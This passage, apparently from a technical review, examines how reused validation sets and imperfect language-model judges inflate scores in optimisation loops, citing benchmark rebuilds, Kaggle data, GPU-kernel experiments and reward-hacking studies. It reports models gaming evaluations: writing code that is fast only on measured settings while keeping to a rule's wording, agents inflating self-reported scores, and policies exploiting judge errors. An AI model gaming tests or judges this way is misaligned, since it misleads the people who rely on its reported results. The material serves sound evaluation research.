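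Bertran and colleagues offer indirect evidence that generators may retain little information specific to a test set. An AI agent developed machine-learning models using scores on a validation set, which served as the reused set. A second agent compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from that prompt without seeing the validation set. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One can then apply the description-length bound to the short prompt instead of the whole transcript. With 17 bits per token and 10,000 items, the error bound is about 0.14, but it applies only to the rebuilt model.

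The method also detected deliberate overfitting. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation performance exceeded held-out performance by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token prompt, but 58 of the other 64 could. However, the agents in the ordinary runs received scores, so these experiments don't show whether strategies shaped by a judge's written criticism would compress as well.

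### Where the criticism comes from

How much written criticism weakens a judge as an independent check also depends on which items it describes. A loop that revises a single essay has no hidden sample to overfit, so the judge's comments can be any length, and the main risk is still that the judge makes mistakes. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) distinguishes such methods, including Self-Refine, from prompt optimisers, which produce a prompt for later use.

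Criticism of training items also does not compromise a separate test set. In GEPA, the records that guide each revision come from training tasks. GEPA uses a separate validation set to score and select candidates, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) explains. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), which applies GEPA to clinical text, never shows the validation inputs or outputs to the model that revises the prompt.

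VERSE gives its optimiser slightly more feedback. After each round, the optimiser receives the validation accuracy, the identifiers of tasks that it fixed or broke, and a count of code errors, but no task content. Wang and colleagues warn that their bound is informative only when the feedback has few possible values relative to the number of tasks. With their validation set of 50 tasks, the bound on the average overstatement after six rounds would be about 0.5 even if the feedback contained only the accuracy.

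Detailed criticism of training items can be useful. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. Feedback on each criterion, with the judge's reasons for marking down the weakest citations, raised the average score on 120 held-out tasks by 0.075. When they replaced it with a single overall number, the score fell by 0.021. They ran each version only twice, so these figures are rough, but the held-out tasks covered new topics, which suggests that the optimiser learned lessons from the detailed criticism that apply beyond the training items.

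It also led the optimiser to copy training answers. In the main experiment, copied answers made up nearly half of the winning prompt, yet the prompt gained only 0.090 on the questions those answers came from, about the same as its gain of 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. The agent's answers already passed the correctness check about 92% of the time, so copying could help only a little. On questions that the agent usually got wrong, copying might have helped much more.

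The validation score still overstated the improvement, even though the criticism was limited to the training set. It rose by 0.202, more than twice the held-out gain. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best of several candidates based on a noisy judge's scores on just 24 validation tasks.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes an optimiser that received item-by-item feedback on the same validation examples it used to select prompts. That optimiser's gains on held-out tests averaged about 61% of its validation gains. Across Lumer and colleagues' three main runs, the figure was about 50%, even though their optimiser received no criticism of the validation tasks. The two projects used different tasks and sample sizes, so this comparison doesn't show that criticism of the validation set is harmless. To measure its effect, a developer would have to run the same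 generator and judge twice, drawing the criticism from the validation set in one run and from a separate set in the other, and then score both results on fresh items.

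## How much reuse has inflated scores in practice

The worst-case bounds guarantee nothing for a test set of 3,000 items that has returned thousands of exact scores. Developers have still reused test sets this heavily for years, and several groups have checked the results against fresh data. In public machine learning competitions, reuse usually inflated scores by less than one percentage point. But in a recent study of GPU programs written by language models, 30% of the measured improvements did not carry over to new conditions.

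### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected new test images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions.

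Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, alongside the drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet already mentioned, but the rankings barely changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
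| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so models with higher original scores lost less accuracy on the new images. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

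This evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Harder images lower a model's accuracy by fewer points when it is already close to 100%, so the best models might lose less even if their scores were slightly inflated. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of difficulty, based on the normal distribution, that allows for this. On its scale, the best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table lost the same amount. On ImageNet, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet, by the equivalent of about 1.5 points of accuracy. Some overfitting could have contributed to this difference, but sampling error in the new test set could account for much of it. Recht and colleagues also note that their data can't rule out inflation that affected every model equally.

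The choice of images had a far larger effect. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They built three ImageNet test sets, all with correct labels. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, fell by 3.2 points on the set with 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with 0.93.

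The attempt to match the original selection frequencies also had a flaw. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that an image's selection frequency can only be estimated, and that matching on noisy estimates biases the new set. With about ten workers per image, some images get a high frequency by luck. If the new pool contained more hard images than the original, the images that appeared to match would tend to be harder than their measured frequencies suggested. Part of the drop in scores would then come from how the researchers built the new set, and the same bias could affect other checks that use newly collected items.

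### What 120 competitions showed

Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the organisers split one test set into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

Accuracy was the measure in 34 of the competitions. In all but one of these, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. In most, the average difference was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance. Five competitions had larger differences. One had a split that wasn't random, one drew all its test data from seven people, and three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items.

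The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of submissions by public score in each of the four competitions with the most submissions. Public and private scores matched closely in two of them. In an insurance competition, the public scores were about a point higher than the private scores. In a speech recognition competition, they were lower by a similar amount, even though participants made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public items.

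A statistical test also found more large gaps than chance should produce. For each submission, it calculated how often a random split of the errors would put the two scores that far apart. Improbable gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, the pattern overfitting would cause. But with nearly 200,000 test items, as in the insurance competition, the test can detect differences too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that mild overfitting probably occurred and suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it.

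Two features of the data make this less reassuring for a feedback loop. Many teams shared those thousands of submissions, so no single team received all the feedback. The most heavily used competition, with 35,247 submissions, is hard to interpret because the paper lists its public set as 249,344 items in the main text but 696 in the appendix.

Roelofs and colleagues did not analyze rankings because near-tied entries can trade many places by chance. Still, a small inflation can decide who appears to be winning. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect Higgs bosons in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had openly "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results.

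### Fresh questions for language models

Language models can also score higher on a benchmark by training on its questions, which is called contamination and requires no feedback from an evaluator. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with new problems written to mirror GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the original problems tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

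*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares the rankings of 47 public models on original, paraphrased and newly generated versions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.997 between the original and paraphrased questions, and no model moved more than three places. Between the original and newly generated questions, it was 0.972.

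They also checked that their method could detect contamination by testing it on models that earlier researchers had trained on the test questions. These models gained about 19 points more than a clean base model did from seeing the original wording instead of the paraphrase. One of them fell 17 places on GSM8K when the scoring switched to paraphrases. Among the public models, the largest such gain was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, but 95% of the gains were at most 3.5 points.

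The 47 models date from about 2024 and vary widely in ability. A benchmark that ranks them in a stable order may still not show whether one revision of a prompt is half a point better than the last, which is the comparison a feedback loop relies on.

Research agents come closer to that situation, because they try many solutions and use a validation score to choose among them. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning tasks taken from Kaggle. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of submissions that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice, and adds that bugs can also inflate validation scores. The figure overstates the effect of reuse,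 because choosing by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test set, which would raise the medal rate even if the validation scores were unbiased.

### Why the inflation was usually small

One explanation is that developers mostly submit models that resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers agree much of the time, and showed in theory and experiment that this similarity makes a test set last longer. For example, if two equally good prompts get different marks on 150 of 1,000 questions, luck typically separates their scores by about 1.2 percentage points. If they differ on only 25 questions, the gap is about half a point. Picking the highest scorer from a group of similar candidates therefore inflates the score less. The paper also found that models become more similar as they improve, so overfitting can become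 harder as a field advances.

Another explanation is that a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit by guessing, as Feldman and colleagues showed for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. This explanation can't be the only one, because a Kaggle competition with just two labels, dog and cat, was not among the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues identified, even though it received 1,225 submissions against 3,750 public images.

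Blum and Hardt offer a third explanation, that developers respond mainly to clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi found that this protects much less when there are several criteria. Recht and colleagues considered this explanation alongside another, that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, and found little evidence for preferring one to the other. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 did make many of the same errors, which fits the limited-range explanation.

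### Compressing what a research agent learned

AI agents make these explanations easier to test, because an experimenter can erase an agent's memory and control exactly what the next agent receives. Bertran and colleagues used this to study how much information from a validation set ends up in a successful strategy.

An agent, a Claude Opus model, worked on eight tasks. Five were classification tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and labelling CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. In the other three, it trained an image generator, a language model, and a reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, except in the language-modelling task, which used 5 million tokens of text. The agent edited its training code, received a validation score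 and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, validation scores stayed close to scores on unused data throughout.

Fresh agents rebuilt the models from 32-token descriptions at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the count was the same with a limit of 64 tokens. All three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A typical description names a kind of network, the size of its layers, a learning rate and a batch size. For one language model with about 30 non-standard settings, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

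The descriptions did carry information. When Bertran and colleagues gave the rebuilding agent a blank description on six tasks, its models were only about as good as the first agent's initial attempt. But the 5% margin for a match was generous. At 94% accuracy, it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, so a strategy whose score contained a point or two of overfitting could easily pass. The comparison with unused data is better evidence against overfitting of that size.

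In a separate experiment, the searching agent received only one bit after each submission: whether the new model beat the best so far. Limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements were fixed in advance. Since the first submission always counts as an improvement, C(49,6), or about 14 million, different histories can lead to the seventh. With 5,000 items, the counting bound on the error is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 for the first submission.

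Bertran and colleagues tighten the bound for right-or-wrong marks by using the fact that scores vary less from sample to sample when accuracy is near 100%. The table gives the result for the final model on the five classification tasks.

| Task | Validation items | Final validation accuracy | Error bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
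| Film-review sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

The actual differences between scores on validation data and unused data were 0 to 1.9 points. On unused data, the agent with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed the agent with full scores on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent was often choosing between strategies that differed enough for one bit to be enough. They conclude that successful strategies tend to be simple to describe to someone who already knows the field, so a long search can end with a model that depends very little on the particular validation items.

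Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting in some runs by letting the agents see the validation examples and ordering them to maximise the score. On CIFAR-10, they also cut the validation set to 200 images and gave 10% of them wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and their scores rose while performance on unused data stalled or fell.

This control is much more extreme than ordinary reuse. It shows that compression can detect memorised examples, but not whether it would detect a small inflation built up from scores alone. Contamination would also undermine the guarantees. Bertran and colleagues argue against contamination, noting that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but acknowledge that only newly collected data would settle the question.

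### GPU programs that recognised the test

Gallego found much larger failures in a loop that did not instruct models to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, in ten scientific computing tasks and twelve cryptography tasks. For each task, the model revised a starting program over 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, it received the program's speed and correctness on about three settings, such as particular grid sizes, and the loop kept a revision only if its combined score rose. After the last round, Gallego tested the surviving program once on a setting the loop had never measured.

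The loop produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. For 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Ten were slower there than the original, four ran at about the same speed as the original, and two gave wrong answers.

Gallego examined each failure and found four ways a program could depend on the settings. One of them had allowed programs to pass the held-out test, so it accounts for none of the sixteen failures. The speeds in the table are multiples of the original program's speed.

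| What happened | Failures | Example | Measured settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program was fast only in the measured settings | 9 | Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Code that the search never ran contained an error | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a check on table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| The method suited the measured data but not other data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
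| The task description revealed the held-out setting, and the model wrote special code for it | 0 | GPT-5.5, an encryption routine | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| The hardware had no speed left to gain | 2 | Opus 4.7, a wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

In the Opus example in the first row, every measured setting used polynomials of degree 2. The model wrote a fast path for degree 2 and left a slow general path for all other degrees, including the held-out degree of 3. The task description forbade fixing such values in advance. The model followed the wording of this rule by having the program read the degree at run time and then choose a path.

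Other cases were harder to see in the code. On another task, Opus roughly doubled the measured speed by rewriting a shared routine, without adding any branch. The held-out setting used that routine 15 times per thread instead of three, which overloaded the processor's fast storage and cut the speed to about a third of the original.

The two programs in the last row were real improvements, but on the held-out setting even the original program was already running close to the limit of the hardware's memory. Some of the other classifications are also debatable. A language model assigned the classifications under written rules, and a second model, which did not see the first model's grades, agreed on 15 of 21 programs.

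Three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the held-out setting. Gallego reran those tasks on all three models, both with and without the disclosure. The disclosure led the models to write special code for the held-out setting in four programs. Only one run without the disclosure produced such code, and in that run GPT-5.5 had guessed a standard size and tuned the program equally well for every size.

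The overall pass rate hardly changed, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. But the held-out speed of GPT-5.5's encryption routine fell from 2.31 times the original with the disclosure to 0.68 times without it. The disclosure had apparently hidden a real failure, although each figure comes from a single run, and Opus's result on the same task improved without the disclosure.

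The 30% figure reflects both reuse and changed conditions, and the study provides no way to separate their effects, so the figure doesn't measure the sampling gap. In the competitions, public and private items came from one pool, but here the held-out setting often had a different type of arithmetic or distribution of data. Some of these programs might have failed even if the loop had used a new batch of similar settings in every round.

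Gallego's mathematical results do isolate the effect of reuse. They assume that the N settings are a random sample and that the generator receives k bits of feedback. The upper bound on the error, from counting transcripts, and the lower bound, from the attack that pairs off groups of inputs, are both of order √(k/N). In a simulation of the attack with 48 settings, six one-bit comparisons raised the measured score by about 14 points out of 100 with no real gain. With the three settings in the experiments, ten one-bit answers give an error bound larger than the whole range of possible scores. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that range would take about 530 settings.

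The attack relies on programs that recognise their setting, and Gallego proves a limit for those that do so by naming individual settings. If a program can name at most L of them, and no setting has a probability above μ, the expected inflation is at most

2σL√(μ/N)

where σ is the amount by which the program can raise or lower its score on a named setting. Suppose a program names 128 sizes, and the evaluator draws 2,048 from about 100,000 equally likely ones. The inflation is then at most 0.018σ. In a simulation where a program could sort all the settings into 128 equally common groups, it was about 0.14σ. The limit does not cover programs that sort settings into broad ranges, such as small and large grids, because a single rule can then apply to thousands of settings at once.

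### What separates the mild cases from the severe ones

The ratio of feedback to items doesn't explain the difference. Even at one bit per submission, the speech recognition competition returned about eight bits per public item. Gallego's loop returned only three to five bits per setting by the same count, yet its failures were far worse.

Whether a submission can treat each item separately seems to matter more. Kaggle participants submitted a label for every test item, so they could in principle have changed their answers one at a time. But most of them presumably trained models on separate data, so a change made for one item also affected many others. A GPU program can read its setting and switch to different code. Programmers often write special code for common sizes to make such programs faster, so the models that wrote these programs could overfit just by following ordinary practice.

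Reuse inflates scores most when the evaluation set is very small. Three of the five Kaggle outliers had tiny test sets, and Gallego's loop had so few settings that a model could tune its program for each one. With larger sets, the inflation is modest. In the forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues, always keeping the highest-scoring candidate overstated the final gain by less than half a point.

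A stronger optimiser alone does not cause overfitting. Claude Opus models searched for hundreds of rounds in Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs without a visible gap, but overfitted in the control runs and in Gallego's loop. A more capable model is presumably better at finding a shortcut when one exists, but none of these studies compared weaker and stronger models under otherwise identical conditions, so they don't show how quickly the risk grows with ability.

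Access to individual examples made a large difference, while the one-bit experiment showed that the level of detail in overall scores made little. In control runs on three of the eight tasks, the agents still trained on the validation data when the validation set stayed at its full size and only the instructions and the access to examples changed. Gallego's models received separate results for each setting, which showed them where special code would raise their scores.

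All these scores came from known answers or direct measurements, so none of the studies tested a language model judge whose mistakes a generator could exploit. The size of the sampling gap depends largely on what the loop revises. A prompt optimiser often has few items and detailed feedback, like the GPU loop, but an ordinary instruction affects many answers at once. So unless the prompt contains copied answers, most of the inflation probably comes from choosing a prompt that scored well by chance, as when Lumer and colleagues selected prompts on 24 tasks. A loop that revises an agent's code or tools is more like the GPU loop, because code can treat each kind of input differently.

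## Why fresh test items do not correct a judge's systematic errors

Every limit on reuse described so far bounds the sampling gap but not the judge's error. A loop can therefore meet its guarantee with a sampling gap of zero while the work gets worse every round.

In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using rewards from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric). Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate benchmark and had both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising even though the benchmark questions had no influence on training and so were fresh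 items throughout.

### Two judges with unlimited data

Suppose each revision of a prompt makes the answers 100 words longer, which improves them at first and later makes them worse. Two judges score the answers. One adds 0.10 to every score. The other starts out accurate but adds 0.10 for every extra 100 words. Both score answers to an unlimited supply of fresh questions, so the sampling gap is zero.

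| Words per answer | Reference standard | Constant-offset judge | Length-rewarding judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The first judge gives every prompt the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so the loop stops at 200 or 300 words. With the second judge, the loop continues to 500 words, where the answers are worse than at the start. None of the second judge's four promotions is a false promotion, because each one raises the population score, so a mechanism such as REUSE would be right to accept them all.

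More data can even make the outcome worse. The last revision raises the second judge's score by only 0.02 and lowers the true quality by 0.08. A strict test would often reject that revision for lack of evidence with a few hundred questions, but would almost always accept it with a million.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the answer, and random noise. Scoring more items averages out the noise but leaves the average bias, which is the judge error. The paper defines reward hacking as growth in that average bias during training. Wahi uses a stricter criterion, that the judge's score rises while independently measured quality falls. In the table, the length-rewarding judge's scores meet the paper's definition from the first revision, even though that revision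 improved the answers, but they meet Wahi's criterion only after 300 words.

### Treating judges as a sample

The theory of reuse can apply to judges if the developer samples them the same way as test items. The argument below is the author's own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose there is a large population of possible judges and the developer draws m of them independently. Each judge gives a submission f an average score between 0 and 1 over unlimited items. The target is T(f), the average of these scores over the whole population of judges. If the developer fixed the submission before drawing the judges, their scores are m independent draws with mean T(f), and Hoeffding's inequality applies with m in place of n:

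P(|panel average − T(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²m)

If the panel has already returned k bits of feedback, the counting argument carries over as well:

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2m))

Nothing in the proof depends on whether the sampled objects are questions or judges. It needs only independence and scores with a limited range.

A single fixed judge gives m = 1. With a 5% chance of failure, ε is then 1.36 before any feedback, which is too large to constrain a score between 0 and 1. ε falls to 0.78 with three judges and 0.45 with nine. Lowering it to 0.05 requires 738 judges, the same as the number of questions needed for a first test, and each further bit of feedback requires about 139 more judges.

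When the panel marks a finite set of items, the error from the items adds to the error from the judges. Going from 1,000 items to 100,000 reduces only the error from the items. With nine judges, the bound stays above 0.45 however many items they mark.

Increasing n reduces the error from the choice of judge in one design, where a different, independently drawn judge marks each item. Each pair of item and judge is then an independent draw, so the average over n pairs behaves like the mean of an ordinary sample. A marking project with hundreds of human raters can come close to this. A developer using language models can't, because there aren't thousands of independently built models to draw from. Rerunning one model with a new random seed only resamples the same judge's noise.

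Even a very large panel estimates only T(f), which need not equal the reference standard. Write judge j's score as

score of judge j = R(f) + C(f) + D_j(f)

where R(f) is the reference-standard score, C(f) is the average error over the whole population of judges, and D_j(f) is judge j's own departure from that average. Adding judges shrinks the average of the D terms towards zero. C(f) is the same for every panel, so it never averages out. If the whole population of judges rewards length as strongly as the one in the table, an infinite panel will also choose 500 words.

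### How much language models err together

Two 2026 studies measured how far language models share their mistakes. Both used a standard formula for correlated measurements. If the errors of m judges have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the panel's average varies as much as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As m grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.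 A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%, even after allowing for some questions being harder than others.

More accurate judges can still make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small-model judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone,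 so choosing judges only for their independence can make a panel less accurate.

These effective numbers can't replace m in the formula for ε. They show whether judges fail on the same items, for answers that nobody optimised against them. A correlation also ignores any error that all judges make at the same rate. Suppose ten judges mark a set of wrong answers and each accepts 10% of them, at random and independently. Their errors are uncorrelated, but the average mark is 0.10 when it should be 0, and it stays at 0.10 with a thousand judges. (A majority vote would remove this particular error, because a wrong answer would rarely win most of the votes.)

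### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Selecting outputs by a judge's score can favor flawed ones even if the generator has no information about the judge's errors. In *best-of-n* selection, a model produces n outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the judge score it above every output without the flaw. The returned output has the flaw whenever at least one of the n candidates does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten candidates, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. A developer who checked the judge on 200 ordinary outputs beforehand would have had an 82% chance of seeing no example of the flaw.

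The usual measure of how far selection has moved the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of returned outputs and the model's original distribution. For best-of-n it obeys

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 0.64 for four candidates, 2.9 for fifty and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had stated as an equality, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates it draws. The formula is nearly exact when the n candidates are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts.

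A small divergence limits how much the judge error can change. If the judge's errors on single outputs all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that

|change in judge error| ≤ M √(divergence / 2)

For four candidates the limit is 0.56M. At twenty candidates it exceeds M, and since the change can never be more than M, the inequality is no longer useful from that point on.

Keeping the divergence budget small to avoid exploitation also limits real improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of possible answers as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a divergence of K can raise average true quality by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect judge.

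The size of the divergence also does not determine whether it does harm. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a judge that scores one of them as perfect. The judge's error starts at 0.33. A large shift away from the overrated output, with a divergence of 0.28, lowers the error to 0.15. A shift towards it with a divergence of only 0.013 raises the error to 0.40.

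Selection may also accomplish nothing if the judge's ranking is only weakly related to quality. In the table-conversion experiments, Kim tried several judges, two scoring formats and three rules for breaking ties. No other combination reliably beat a random choice on both datasets, although better candidates were available.

### When quality rises before it falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as a system optimises harder against an imperfect judge. Their judges were *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human marking was too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on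 its verdicts and used these as judges. Models from the GPT-3 series generated the answers.

The small judge's score kept rising, while the score from the large "gold" model rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score's change from its starting value fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and both coefficients depend on the judge and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000, and it predicted the gold score well.

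Random errors alone can't explain the fall in quality. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so quality still rises whenever the score does. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must depend on the answer and worsen as answers become unusual. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They expect errors of this kind to account for most of the decline they saw.

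Larger judges and judges trained on more data resisted optimisation better. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but did not exploit the judge noticeably more. This is only weak evidence about current systems, because Gao and colleagues considered their models not capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

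Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n and several related methods, the curve of true quality has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The outcome depends on which outputs the judge misjudges. Wahi's framework paper includes a model with five possible outputs and two faulty judges. Judge A overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the generator normally produces. Judge B overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what it normally produces. The scores below follow from Wahi's figures.

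| Candidates | Judge A's score | True quality under A | Judge B's score | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A developer who compared the two judges with human marks on ordinary outputs would choose judge A, since its average is off by only 0.01. With 1,000 candidates, however, it is off by 0.90. The developer could not detect the turn after eight candidates from judge A's own scores, so Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best stopping point requires some access to true quality.

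Data from the reference standard does help, because it can improve the judge itself. To measure how much, Aouad and colleagues trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. They then selected from up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality that each judge could achieve. This maximum grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to about the fourth power. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for that exact formula.

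### Models trained against one judge and marked by another

Studies from 2026 found the same divergence with language model judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, on 300 test prompts in each field, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

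| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of what the model had learned from the weak judge was how to get credit it didn't deserve. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. For instance, both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or that mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

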